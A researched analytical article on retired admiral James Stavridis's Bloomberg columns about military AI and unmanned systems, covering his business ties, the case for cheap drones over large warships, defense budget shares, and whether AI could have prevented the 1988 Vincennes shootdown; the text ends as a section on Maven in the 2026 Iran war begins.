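# James Stavridis's Bloomberg Opinion columns on military AI

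## The author, the column and his business interests

James Stavridis, born in 1955, is a retired US Navy admiral and a former military commander of NATO. He writes a column on defense and foreign policy for Bloomberg Opinion, Bloomberg's commentary section. Since at least 2020 he has argued in some of these columns that artificial intelligence and uncrewed craft will change how wars are fought, and that the Pentagon spends too much on large crewed ships, aircraft and tanks. His doctorate is in international relations, and he writes about technology as a former commander, usually with a story from one of his military postings.

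### The career behind the arguments

Stavridis graduated from the US Naval Academy in 1976 and spent most of his time at sea in surface warships. He captained the destroyer USS Barry from 1993 to 1995 and took a squadron of destroyers to the Persian Gulf in 1998. He has used both commands for comparison in his columns. *Trump's big, beautiful battleship is a sitting duck*, published in January 2026, compares a proposed battleship with the Barry's class, which he calls the workhorses of the fleet. *Navy's latest task force sailing without onboard crew*, published some years earlier, compares the eight destroyers he led in the Gulf with Task Force 59, a then-new Navy unit there built around drones.

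After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Navy chose Stavridis, then a newly selected one-star admiral, to lead Deep Blue, a small group of officers looking for new tactics and technology. They worked on rotating crews so that ships could stay abroad longer, and on using naval special forces in landlocked Afghanistan. In *Six Ways the U.S. Isn't Ready for Wars of the Future* (2020), Stavridis credited the group with "some hits and some misses" and described his own forecasts as partly an extrapolation from its work. One of its lieutenants, Michael Brasseur, went on to command Task Force 59. Stavridis, his former boss, has praised the task force in two columns, relying on Brasseur's own account and quoting him in one of them.

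From 2002 to 2004 Stavridis led the carrier Enterprise and its escorts, and he says his interest in unmanned craft began there. In his September 2022 column *Iran's Drone Piracy Shows How Naval Warfare Is Changing*, he recalled that the group received experimental vessels from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's office for risky new technology, and used them to watch the northern Gulf for smugglers and terrorists. As head of US Southern Command from 2006 to 2009, responsible for operations in Central and South America and the Caribbean, he requested and received unmanned vessels to use against drug runners.

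His last post was Supreme Allied Commander at NATO, which he held from 2009 to 2013, including during the alliance's 2011 campaign in Libya. In a 2023 column, which the Butler Eagle ran as *Ukraine war may become a proving ground for AI*, he recalled that the force had struggled to avoid killing civilians and to pick the best targets, and suggested that AI could have helped with both.

This record qualifies him to write about how many sailors and how much money a warship needs, and about how a commander chooses targets under pressure, but less so about AI itself. He left the Navy in 2013, before the current generation of AI. In 2020 he wrote that his view of the field also drew on "industry work from my post-military career" and on a fellowship at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which does research for the military.

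### The column

Bloomberg publishes three to five of his columns in most months. They run to about a thousand words or fewer, which leaves room for a recommendation and some examples but seldom for a costed alternative. Tribune Content Agency syndicates them to other outlets, and they have appeared in small American dailies such as the Butler Eagle in Pennsylvania and the Herald in Everett, Washington, as well as in Asharq Al-Awsat's English edition and the Japan Times. Bloomberg ran the battleship column with its usual notice that the piece reflects the author's personal views and not necessarily those of its editorial board or owners, and he does not write on behalf of the Navy or NATO either.

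The columns discuss machines with very different degrees of autonomy. An unmanned system is an aircraft, ship or vehicle with no crew aboard, whether a distant operator or software steers it. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Many unmanned systems are not autonomous weapons, since a remote pilot may do all the aiming or the craft may carry only cameras. There is also a wide range between remote control and full autonomy. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Steckler (2026) describes the cheap drones now changing the battlefields of Ukraine and the Middle East as "semi-autonomous".

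"Human in the loop" means that a person must approve each use of lethal force. In 2020 Stavridis wrote that societies would have to gradually work through taking the "person out of the loop".

A drone swarm consists of many drones that coordinate their movements and attacks through software, without a pilot for each. The coordination is what matters, and a hundred drones with a hundred pilots do not make a swarm. In an essay written outside the Bloomberg column in 2024, Ackerman and Stavridis, in *Drone Swarms Are About to Change the Balance of Military Power*, drew the line in the same place: they considered today's drones a manageable threat, and expected hundreds of them harnessed to AI to become a tool of conquest. (Elliot Ackerman is also his co-author on three novels about future war.)

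A decision-support system is software that sorts data and recommends targets or actions but leaves the decision to people. The largest recent example is from the 2026 war with Iran. The US military struck more than 13,000 targets and, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), used AI tools to help plan the operations by pulling intelligence together, helping rank targets and assembling strike packages (the sets of aircraft and weapons assigned to a mission).

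### How much of the column concerns AI

Judging by the titles, very little of the column is about military AI. Stavridis posts monthly lists of his columns on his website, such as *The Admiral's December 2025 Commentary and Media Appearances* (2025). That list and those for January, March, April, May, June, July and October 2026 contain 31 Bloomberg titles, which fall roughly into the groups below.

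| Subject | Columns | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, the Gulf and the rest of the Middle East | 13 | "How to Open the Strait of Hormuz"; "Was the War in Iraq a Total Disaster?" |
| NATO, Europe, Russia and Ukraine | 7 | "Can Europe Protect Itself if the US Left NATO?" |
| US forces, weapons and bases | 4 | "Trump's Big, Beautiful Battleship Is a Sitting Duck" |
| Greenland and the Arctic | 2 | "Greenland Is Too Important to Invade" |
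| Venezuela and the strikes on drug boats | 2 | "Why the Boat Strike Debate Matters" |
| Japan, India and the Pacific | 2 | "How Japan Should Spend Its Soaring Defense Budget" |
| Books | 1 | "3 Books Explain China, Russia and the Next Economic Collapse" |

Eleven of the thirteen columns in the top row are about Iran or the Strait of Hormuz. Some placements are judgment calls. For example, "Can Airpower Alone Win a War?" names no country, but it came out on March 2, during the war with Iran. None of the 31 titles mentions AI.

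A column's title is a poor guide to its contents, though. The battleship column is mostly about the ship itself, but near the end Stavridis argues that cheap unmanned vessels and drone swarms would be a better use of the money. In the June 2026 column *The Pentagon Needs to Create the Green Berets of Tech*, Stavridis (2026) backed a Cyber Force, a dedicated military organization for cyberwarfare, and left open whether it should be a service of its own. Only the full text shows that he expects AI to let the force start with about half the staff that a Washington think tank had estimated. "US Bases Overseas Are Becoming Prime Targets" could easily discuss drones too, but the title doesn't indicate whether it does. Newspapers also change headlines, as the Herald did with the Task Force 59 column.

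The tally also leaves out February, August, September and November 2026. Stavridis certainly wrote in at least one of those months, since he was promoting a Bloomberg column on China's military purge around the start of February. Any retired admiral will write more about the Gulf in a year with a war there, so a count for 2021 or 2022 might look different.

These are the Bloomberg columns that bear most directly on AI and unmanned systems:

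- July 10, 2020, "Six Ways the U.S. Isn't Ready for Wars of the Future": AI and autonomous systems head his list of six areas for the Pentagon to watch.
- About late 2021, "Navy's latest task force sailing without onboard crew": he holds up Task Force 59 as a model and complains that older programs still absorb the budget. (The Herald's copy carries no date; the Navy created the unit in September 2021.)
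- September 2022, "Iran's Drone Piracy Shows How Naval Warfare Is Changing": he draws lessons from Iran's brief capture of American sea drones.
- About June 1, 2023, "Ukraine war may become a proving ground for AI": he surveys what AI could do for commanders, drone control, deception, supply and cyberattack.
- January 8, 2026, "Trump's Big, Beautiful Battleship Is a Sitting Duck": he prefers many cheaper platforms, including unmanned ones, to a few huge ships.
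- June 11, 2026, "The Pentagon Needs to Create the Green Berets of Tech": he backs a Cyber Force and counts on AI to keep it small.

The list has a gap from mid-2023 to the end of 2025, and other records suggest this is mostly because he wrote little about military AI in that period. The Japan Times' page of his work, *James Stavridis*, has twenty columns from May 2023 to August 2025, and the only one on AI is the 2023 column above. Eight of the twenty date from 2025 and deal with Russia, Ukraine, Iran and the firing of American generals. The page is only a sample, since the Japan Times chooses columns to suit its own readers, but titles on his own lists show a similar focus, with Iran in June 2025 and Russia and Ukraine in September. He returns to military AI every year or two, in a column mainly about wars and alliances.

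### Business interests

Since leaving the Navy, Stavridis has been dean of the Fletcher School, Tufts University's graduate school of international affairs, and has built a second career in business. His main business tie is to Carlyle, a global investment firm. In a 2020 column, Bloomberg described him as a consultant to Carlyle and chair of the board of counselors at McLarty Associates, an advisory firm, and he mentioned that he advised several companies in the satellite industry. By the time of the Task Force 59 column, he was Carlyle's vice chairman of global affairs.

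The fullest disclosure is the author's note that the Butler Eagle printed with the 2023 column on AI, which lists the Carlyle post and eight boards. Two of the eight companies sell digital security products. Fortinet sells network protection, and PreVeil sells encrypted email and file storage. The other six are Ankura Consulting Group, American Water Works, Neuberger Berman, Michael Baker, NFP and Titan Holdings. The note adds that he had advised Shield Capital, which invests in cybersecurity. The note under the January 2026 battleship column lists only one business tie, Carlyle. Five months later, Bloomberg's note under the Cyber Force column leaves out Carlyle and lists the boards of Aon, Fortinet and Ankura.

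The January note doesn't mention a directorship at a cybersecurity company, but Stavridis very probably held one at the time, since Fortinet appears in both 2023 and June 2026. The most likely explanation is harmless. All three companies in the June note do business connected with cyberattacks (Aon arranges insurance against them, and Ankura consults on them), so Bloomberg may fit the note to the column's subject. That would also explain why the note omits his post at Carlyle, which he still held on February 17, 2026, when he gave the Economic Club of Florida talk billed as *21st Century Geopolitics and Investments* (2026).

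As of mid-2026, Stavridis still holds his seats at Fortinet, Aon and Ankura. He was at Carlyle until at least February. PreVeil does not appear in the June note. His work with Shield Capital was already described in the past tense in 2023.

Stavridis disclosed another tie in the text of a September 2022 column. After explaining that the sea drones Iran had seized run on sun and wind and need no refueling, he added in parentheses that he had been an adviser to Saildrone, their maker. It is unclear from his wording whether he still held the role. Asharq Al-Awsat ran the column without an author's note, but its readers could still learn of the connection because the disclosure was in the body of the piece.

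These ties matter because he wants the Pentagon to move money out of large traditional programs and into drones, AI and cyber defense, and he has advised or helped to direct companies that sell sea drones and digital security. A Cyber Force of the kind he proposed in June would coordinate defenses across government and private business, which is Fortinet's market. The Carlyle post is relevant to a wider range of subjects. At the Florida event he put the chance that Iran's government would fall at about one in three and discussed the effect on oil supplies, so he also offers investors the judgments he offers newspaper readers. Nothing in the disclosures shows that a company shaped a column. The more ordinary risk is that someone who hears regularly from the makers of new systems will readily recall their successes and may hear less about their failures.

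These interests don't make him wrong about whether a $9 billion ship can survive a missile attack, and anyone can check the prices, fleet sizes and sinkings he cites. His views also predate most of these ties. In 2013, as he was leaving NATO for Tufts, *Admiral Stavridis Embraces Fashionable Warfare*, from the Lexington Institute, a defense think tank, mocked him for proposing a future built on special forces, unmanned vehicles and cyber skills, with no place for tanks, fighters or amphibious ships. He called for a Cyber Force in 2020, six years before the column that carried the Fortinet disclosure. Not all his advice favors newcomers, either. In the battleship column he also recommended more nuclear-powered submarines, which are among the most expensive and traditional naval programs. His interests are a reason for more care with claims that rest on his word alone, such as his estimate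 that AI could halve the staff of a Cyber Force, for which he cited his experience but gave no calculation.

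## Cheap unmanned systems against large warships

Stavridis's most consistent argument about military technology is that money should move from large crewed platforms to many cheap unmanned ones. He made this argument between 2021 and 2026 in three Bloomberg columns and a Wall Street Journal essay with Ackerman. He claims both that drones and missiles have made big ships too easy to sink and that small unmanned craft could do those ships' work, and the two claims need separate evidence.

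### From Task Force 59 to the battleship

The Navy created Task Force 59 in Bahrain on September 9, 2021, to bring unmanned systems and AI quickly into its operations in the region (Franklin, 2021, *U.S. 5th Fleet Launches New Task Force to Integrate Unmanned Systems*). Stavridis's column "The Navy Gets Its Drone Fleet Into the Water" followed in Bloomberg by September 21, as a link in War News Updates' *U.S. Navy Launches A New Drone Task Force* (2021) shows. The Herald reprinted it on September 23.

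The unit's main job was surveillance, which included tracking Iranian ships, aircraft and submarines and surveying the coast. It was also to escort tankers. Stavridis argued that it would do this cheaply because the crew is the most expensive part of any platform. He complained that the Pentagon was still committed to "big legacy programs" such as aircraft carriers, nuclear submarines, long-range bombers and tanks.

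A year later Iran twice seized American sea drones in the Gulf within two weeks. In a column dated September 7, 2022, Stavridis drew four lessons. He expected unmanned systems to put growing pressure on large, costly ones. He also expected rivals to capture drones in order to copy them, and suggested a self-destruct mechanism for any drone that loses its signal. He wanted better links among sea drones, aircraft, satellites and special forces, and he urged the Pentagon to work more with technology companies and across the services. (He had advised the drones' maker, as he disclosed.)

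The drone seizures are weak evidence against large ships. The drones could not resist, and Stavridis conceded that strong defenses would be too expensive to justify on them. Crewed American warships recovered the drones within hours.

The 2024 essay, more ambitious, appeared in the Wall Street Journal on March 14, the day before Axios' *Pentagon stares down "drone swarm" threat* (2024) summarized it. Ackerman and Stavridis built it around the OODA loop, a theory that the retired Air Force pilot John Boyd developed from the mid-1970s on. In this theory, each side in a fight repeatedly observes, orients itself, decides and acts, and the faster side gains the advantage. A ship's crew facing a drone has to spot it, assess the threat, choose a countermeasure and fire. By the essay's count, US forces had managed this in all but one of more than 150 drone attacks since October 2023. Hundreds of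 AI-directed drones would require more of these decisions at once than people could make, so Ackerman and Stavridis expected the defender to need AI too, leading to a contest of "swarm versus swarm".

But if AI can also speed up the defender's OODA loop, decision speed alone doesn't determine who wins, and ammunition may matter more. The battleship that President Trump proposed in December 2025 would have 128 missile launch tubes, shared between air defense and attacks on land. Even with several small missiles in some of the tubes, the crew could make every decision correctly and still run out of missiles. Limited ammunition is a better reason to fear swarms than the speed of the OODA loop, but the essay doesn't develop it.

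In his column of January 8, 2026, Stavridis wrote that the ship, the first of a "Trump class", would displace more than 30,000 tons, about three times as much as a current destroyer, and carry a crew of 600 to 800. He put the price at roughly $9 billion a ship and $10 billion to $15 billion for the first, the Defiant, and doubted that any would be ready before 2035. Three of the weapons meant to justify the ship, an electromagnetic gun, an anti-aircraft laser and a hypersonic missile, had no operational version. His cost figures now look low. The naval strategist James Holmes reports in *The US Navy Will Never Build the $18,000,000,000 Trump-Class Battleships* (2026) that the Congressional Budget Office estimates about $18 billion a ship, against roughly $13 billion for a nuclear carrier.

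Stavridis's alternative was "distributed firepower", which means spreading weapons across many cheaper platforms instead of a few large ones. He suggested low-cost, partly submerged unmanned vessels that would control drone swarms or fire missiles at land targets. He also liked fully underwater drones and, at greater expense, more nuclear submarines. In 2021 he had listed submarines among legacy programs, but now he called them the "apex predators of the oceans". Submarines are large, crewed and very expensive, but they are hard to find, so his objection to the battleship seems to be mostly about visibility, and less about size or crews than some of his phrasing suggests.

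Stavridis also changed his account of the Moskva, the Russian flagship that Ukraine sank in April 2022. In 2022 he thought drones were probably central to the sinking, but in 2026 he credited American intelligence and land-based cruise missiles. On the later account, the sinking is still a good example of the danger to large warships near a hostile coast, but it is weak evidence of what cheap drones can do.

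### The 3 percent

In the 2021 column, Stavridis wrote that cyber, AI and unmanned systems together received less than $20 billion of a defense budget of about $700 billion, which is under 2.9%. A current equivalent has to be pieced together from separate figures. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026), and the trade publication MeriTalk put cyber at about $15.1 billion. The far larger request for 2027 includes $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a small Pentagon office that tests and buys drones, and $20.5 billion for cyber. MeriTalk also reported $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems.

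| Budget | Cyber, AI and unmanned systems | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, using Stavridis's figures | under $20 billion | about $700 billion | under 2.9% |
| Fiscal 2026, leaving out AI | $28.5 billion | about $1.06 trillion | 2.7% |
| Fiscal 2027, full request | $133.6 billion | $1.5 trillion | 8.9% |
| Fiscal 2027, without reconciliation | about $34 billion | $1.15 trillion | 3.0% |

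The 2026 total comes from Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), which described the $1.5 trillion request as 42% larger than that year's budget. The categories don't match perfectly, and the table omits some drones that the services buy for themselves, so the figures are reliable only as rough sizes.

On paper, the share has tripled, but most of the increase depends on reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reported that only $1 billion of the autonomy group's money is in the regular budget, and called the arrangement a gamble. The AI request includes $46 billion for a "sovereign AI arsenal", which probably depends on the same reconciliation bill. The Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview*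 has a line of $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy", just large enough to cover both. The Democrats' victory in both houses of Congress in November 2026 has made the gamble riskier. Without the bill, the share would be about what Stavridis found in 2021.

A small share of the budget doesn't prove neglect, however, because cheap weapons should take up little of it. At $20,000 each, a million drones would cost $20 billion. The number of working systems in the field would be a better measure.

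### What 650,000 drones would have to do

In their essay, Ackerman and Stavridis calculated that the $13 billion carrier Gerald R. Ford costs as much as 650,000 Iranian Shahed attack drones at $20,000 each. They added that only a few hits could cripple and perhaps sink the ship. The arithmetic is correct, but it compares a ship that serves for decades with weapons that each fly once, and it leaves out almost everything involved in getting a drone to a carrier.

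A Shahed flies at roughly 115 miles an hour, and the basic model heads for fixed coordinates. It takes more than five hours to fly 600 miles, and in that time a carrier moving at 30 knots can travel about 180 miles. The attacker therefore needs satellites, aircraft or other drones to track the ship and relay its position, or better sensors on the attacking drones, and either option raises the price. Range also limits where the attacker can launch from. If a truck carries five drones, even a thousand drones need 200 trucks, all within range of the same area of sea and ready to launch at about the same time.

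Each drone that gets through carries roughly 100 pounds of explosive, much less than a typical anti-ship missile. A few hits might well stop a carrier from launching aircraft, but sinking it would be harder. Ackerman and Stavridis described Shaheds as best at blinding radars, disrupting communications and attacking small groups of troops. They also conceded that American defenses made it very unlikely that even a few dozen Shaheds could land direct hits.

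But the attacker needs far fewer than 650,000 drones. If disabling a carrier took 10,000, they would cost $200 million, about 1.5% of the ship's price. Even at $100,000 each, roughly the price of the American Switchblade, they would cost $1 billion, less than 8%. The attacker would keep its cost advantage even with very high losses. The price comparison cannot show whether thousands of drones could find the ship and arrive together, which remains uncertain.

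Ackerman and Stavridis expected AI to solve that problem but admitted that it had not yet done so. A month earlier, *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, had found that drones in Ukraine were mostly under human control, were not broadly networked, and had localized effects because they were small.

### The problem of distance

Others have gone further than Stavridis. In *The Navy needs a 180-degree pivot*, the retired Army general John Ferrari proposes ending crewed naval aviation, building tens of thousands of mostly small vessels and aiming for millions of drones a year. The naval historian Steven Wills, who works for a research center at the Navy League, which campaigns for a strong fleet, replied to Ferrari in *The Navy needs a high/low mix of manned and unmanned platforms*. Much of his reply also applies to Stavridis.

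Wills first notes that the US Navy fights far from home and often far from any friendly base. Small craft take a long time to cross an ocean, may arrive with storm damage, and then need frequent supplies of fuel and weapons, which larger ships have to carry. An enemy will also try to jam the links that control them. Ukraine launched its Black Sea attacks mainly from its own coast, an advantage the United States would not have in the Pacific. In the Red Sea, drones had to fly hundreds of miles at low speed to reach American ships, which gave the crews plenty of time to find them and shoot them down.

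This is a strong objection to replacing the fleet with small craft, but a weaker defense of large ships. In a war over Taiwan, China would be fighting near its own coast. American ships would be in something like the Moskva's position, and the United States could suffer losses like Russia's in the Black Sea. Wills accepts that coastal waters are dangerous for surface warships, and adds that cruise missiles and mines had already made them so.

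Stavridis's proposal partly addresses range and payload, since it doesn't rely on patrol boats. Nuclear submarines can cross any ocean, and a semi-submersible carrying missiles would not be limited by the short range of a small drone. But he gives no size, range, price or number for these vessels. Keeping them low-cost is harder if they must be able to fight across the Pacific, because fuel, weapons and seaworthiness all require a bigger hull.

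One of Wills's examples is a Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency unmanned ship, also named Defiant, with 16 missile tubes. As a rough comparison, eight such ships would match the battleship's 128 tubes. If a battleship costs $18 billion, the eight would be cheaper at any price below $2.25 billion each, and an enemy would have to hit all of them to remove the same firepower. They would lack the battleship's large radar, so they would need targeting data from elsewhere, and they would have no crew to repair damage at sea. Wills wants to use them as extra magazines for crewed ships, which is a form of distributed firepower and brings the two men closer than the titles of their articles suggest. They still differ over whether the money should come from the budget for the next large warship.

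### Ships and bases in the Iran war

American warships have done well against Iran in 2026. According to *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026), the destroyer Spruance returned to San Diego on November 13 after a 12-month deployment in which it shot down 12 drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles and fired dozens of Tomahawk missiles at Iran. In early September Iran attacked a carrier and a destroyer. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, said both ships evaded the attacks without casualties (Ben Ari, 2026, *US hits 3 Iranian tankers after IRGC fires missiles at Navy warships*). Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed that ballistic missiles had damaged both ships and forced them to withdraw (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026, *Iran claims missile strikes on US carrier, destroyer*). Within days the US denied another Iranian claim, of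 strikes on two destroyers (Naval Today, 2026, *US denies Iranian claims of strikes on two navy destroyers*). The American account is more believable, if only because thousands of sailors would know about a damaged carrier.

But Ackerman and Stavridis had warned about hundreds of drones and missiles at once, far more than sixteen over a whole deployment. In *'Slow-Motion Defeat'* (2026), the political scientist Robert Kelly pointed out that Iran mostly left the carriers alone and aimed at bases. He counted 15 bases with substantial damage and noted how quickly the defenders had used up interceptors. The damage in Bahrain left the Navy struggling to support its ships, including the carrier Abraham Lincoln. The Navy's top officer told sailors that it would not return to the Bahrain base "anytime soon" (Ceder and Simkins (2026), *Navy not returning to damaged Bahrain base ‘anytime soon,’ top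 officer says*). The attacks resumed in November after a two-month lull, and on November 17 Iranian drones targeted an American radar facility in Bahrain (Associated Press (2026), *Iran launches a third round of strikes on Bahrain*).

The contrast partly reflects Iran's choice of targets. It is also consistent with the difficulty of finding a moving ship, which is the hardest step in an attack and is unnecessary against a base at a fixed location. Both missiles and drones damaged the bases, so the war doesn't show what drones could have done alone.

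In October, Stavridis turned to bases in *US bases overseas are becoming prime targets* (Stavridis, 2026). The column begins with the Pentagon's withdrawal of a dozen B-1 bombers from Fairford in England after reported warnings of an Iranian drone attack. He compared the threat to Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia by truck in June 2025 and used them against strategic bombers. The United States has roughly 750 installations in more than 80 countries. He wanted the country to review its agreements with host nations, share more intelligence with them, and check every base for its exposure to drones, including those that tunnel or come by sea. He also wanted it to expand the Phoenix Ravens, an Air Force group that guards aircraft abroad, and close or shrink some bases.

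These are sensible measures against a truckload of drones outside the fence, but guards and better agreements would do little against the long-range attacks that wrecked the base in Bahrain. Shrinking the network would help more. The Council on Foreign Relations' *To Base or Not to Base* (July 2026) similarly described a growing case for moving American forces farther from Iran's missiles.

That creates a problem for his plans at sea, and he doesn't discuss it. Small unmanned craft depend more on nearby bases than large ships do. Task Force 59 began in Bahrain, and it is unclear where it operates now. Destroyers also need ports, but the Spruance could stay away from home for a year.

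The idea behind the task force has nevertheless spread. In August 2026 Central Command launched Task Force Falcon Strike with regional partners. It will use one-way attack drones in the air, on the surface and underwater, according to *CENTCOM launches multinational attack drone task force* (Stassis, 2026). By contrast, the unit Stavridis praised in 2021 mostly did surveillance.

### Fewer battleships, but few swarms

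The battleship may never be built. In July the White House asked for $1 billion in a stopgap spending bill to begin buying parts, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan headwinds buffet $1B ‘anomaly’ for Trump battleship* (2026) found opposition in both parties. Congressional appropriators then moved to cancel that sum and most of the design money as premature, leaving about $80 million, according to American reports summarized by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *眼看“特朗普”级战列舰项目要黄，美政府紧急提拨款申请* (Chen, 2026). By the end of November the ship faced resistance in both the outgoing Congress and the new one, according to *Some of Trump's defense priorities are likely to die* (Walsh, 2026).

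Stavridis was right to doubt the ship's prospects, but only some of its opponents want his alternative. By Chen's account, the Republican senators behind the cuts objected to cost and timing and wanted the money for munitions and missile defense. Adam Smith, the Democrat expected to lead the House Armed Services Committee, is closer to Stavridis, since he wants a mix of high-end systems and cheap, expendable ones instead of nuclear-powered battleships. Holmes also expects the Navy never to build the ship, citing its price, its unproven weapons and the single shipyard able to build it, but still considers the logic of large warships sound.

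Buying drones has been harder than Stavridis suggests in his columns. Steckler, who flew for the Army, groups the obstacles to autonomous drones under eight headings, including technology, military culture, industry and oversight. The Biden administration began the Replicator program in 2023 and promised several thousand autonomous systems by August 2025, but the program delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, which had performed poorly in Ukraine. American manufacturers can't use cheap Chinese components, and one told Steckler that building in the United States was "literally 100 times more expensive", so the $20,000 price of a Shahed is a poor guide to what the Pentagon would pay. Builders of unmanned ships also have to compete with data centers for engines.

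Swarming is the weakest of these capabilities. Steckler found it immature, vulnerable to jamming and still dependent on at least one pilot. In January 2026, the head of a Ukrainian company that makes drone autonomy called the state of the field "overstated". The best object-recognition models that fit on a drone's computer perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions. More modest uses of AI already work well. Steckler cites a 2025 estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. One company sells guidance modules for $300 each.

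The cheap approach has also had one clear success. SpektreWorks, with perhaps 15 employees, copied the Shahed's design for a cheap American attack drone called LUCAS. The company won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and the drone was flying in combat against Iran less than a year later. Stavridis's complaint that the Pentagon moves too slowly looks well founded when a firm that small can do this. But producing many LUCAS drones is still far from getting them to hunt for targets as a coordinated group.

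### What would settle it

The main question is whether AI-directed swarms can defeat defended warships far out at sea. The Iran war has not tested this, and the Black Sea is too small to test it. In a convincing test, at least a hundred drones would travel several hundred miles to attack a moving ship with escorts, under jamming and without a pilot for each drone. Enough would have to get through to stop the ship from fighting, and the cost would have to include the systems that found the target and carried the drones within range. The Navy could try much of this in an exercise against an empty old ship protected by real defenses. If the defenders beat off repeated attacks of that size and still had missiles left, the low price of drones would matter much less.

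Success would support the warning about large ships, but the case for replacing them needs a separate test. The Navy would have to send a group of armed unmanned vessels across the Pacific, keep them working for months without a nearby base, and have them hit targets while an opponent jammed their communications. For comparison, the Spruance covered more than 88,000 nautical miles on its last deployment.

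## AI advice to commanders and human control of lethal force

Stavridis's mid-2023 Bloomberg column, "Ukraine War May Become a Proving Ground for AI", describes six military uses of AI, including drone swarms. He put advice to commanders first and supported it by claiming that AI could have prevented one of the US Navy's worst mistakes, a much bolder claim than anything he wrote about swarms.

### The six uses

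The column, as the Butler Eagle printed it, begins with battlefield decisions "at every level". Stavridis imagined an AI adviser that would take in millions of data points, compare a radar picture with a vast number of similar situations, and tell an officer what he was looking at. AI would also help select targets by pointing a commander to the weakest parts of an enemy's supply chain. He thought it could easily have given NATO the better targeting it lacked in Libya. In Ukraine, AI-controlled swarms could destroy Russian armor and make Russia waste air-defense missiles.

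He also recommended using AI for deception. A fake picture of the Pentagon in flames had briefly pushed stocks down the week before, and he suggested that Ukraine flood Russia with AI-generated images and false stories. In logistics, he expected AI to predict breakdowns and untangle supply lines. He ended with cyberattacks, which he thought might be the most dangerous use of AI.

Stavridis wrote that AI could "dramatically reduce" accidental killings of civilians, but said almost nothing about how such systems fail. His discussion of deceiving Russian commanders with fake images suggests that Russian fakes could also mislead the software that advises Ukrainian commanders. Such software may also give bad advice in situations unlike anything in its training data, or when its records are out of date.

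### What the Vincennes recorded

Stavridis's main example is the cruiser USS Vincennes. On July 3, 1988, it was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot down the airliner, which had about 290 people aboard. He wrote that the tactical action officer had mistaken the airliner for a military jet, and that an AI adviser "almost certainly would have identified a civilian aircraft".

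The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, traces the error to other crew members. Fogarty's team could compare their testimony with tapes from Aegis, the ship's combined radar and weapons-control system.

| | What the data showed | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | A steady climb, to 13,500 feet when the missiles hit | A descent in the last half minute or so before the order to fire |
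| Identification signal | Only Mode III, which any aircraft can send | Mode II, with a code the crew linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide civilian airway, about 3 miles off its center | A turn toward an attack position |
| Speed | About 380 knots near the end | 445 knots, in the ship's report afterward |

The identification supervisor had labeled the plane an F-14. He had selected it on a separate panel at takeoff, then left the panel receiving signals from the area around Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the plane flew on. The military code probably came from another aircraft on the ground there. The panel did not follow a selected plane automatically, so its design contributed to the mistake.

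The false descent is harder to explain. The tactical information coordinator called out a falling altitude, reportedly yelling by the end, although his own screen would have shown it rising. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what he already believes. The captain's main adviser on air defense passed the report on without checking the screen in front of him, and later said he had trusted the people he worked with.

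Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then repeated the mistakes in Washington. In his first public account, he described a plane diving outside its normal corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

### How much an adviser could have helped

Fogarty's report supports Stavridis. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that the captain "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on its data. Software reading the altitude directly would very likely have contradicted the claim that the aircraft was descending.

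But recognizing a climb is easier than identifying an airliner. In his review of the report, Crowe noted that Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft, and he thought the sensors had given no clear evidence that the plane was not an F-14. Iran's air force also used the airfield the plane had left, and F-14s had recently moved there. The plane departed 27 minutes behind any scheduled commercial flight and did not answer warnings. An attacker could also send a civilian signal. Crowe argued that even without the F-14 label, the crew would have treated the plane as "unidentified assumed hostile".

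General George Crist, then head of US Central Command, gave more weight to the false reports of a descent and thought the last one "may have been pivotal". He also ordered a correction to local guidance, which had labeled all tracks from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". An AI adviser following that guidance would have started with the same bias as the crew.

About three minutes before the Vincennes fired its missiles, an officer on board correctly told the captain that the plane was possibly commercial, and the captain acknowledged him. According to the fuller copy of the U.S. Department of Defense report, a crew member on the nearby frigate Sides judged that it was a pilgrimage flight. He remembered reporting this, but the Sides's tactical action officer did not remember hearing it. An AI adviser would have had to get through to a captain who was also managing a gun battle and had less than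 four minutes between learning of the plane and deciding to fire.

"Almost certainly" is therefore too strong. An AI adviser would probably have rated the plane as more likely civilian than military, and that might have been enough to make the captain wait. But it can't have had many recorded cases of airliners crossing a naval battle to learn from, let alone the "infinite number" Stavridis imagined. Much simpler technology could also have helped. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, and both Fogarty and Crowe recommended adding it.

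The air-defense adviser trusted his colleagues when he should have trusted his screen. This is roughly the opposite of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Teaching officers to trust the screen would help in a case like the Vincennes but make things worse when the screen is wrong.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The 2026 war with Iran tested AI advice on a far larger scale. Admiral Brad Cooper, whom Stavridis had quoted in his Task Force 59 column, ran the American campaign as head of Central Command. His forces used the Maven Smart System, decision-support software made by Palantir.

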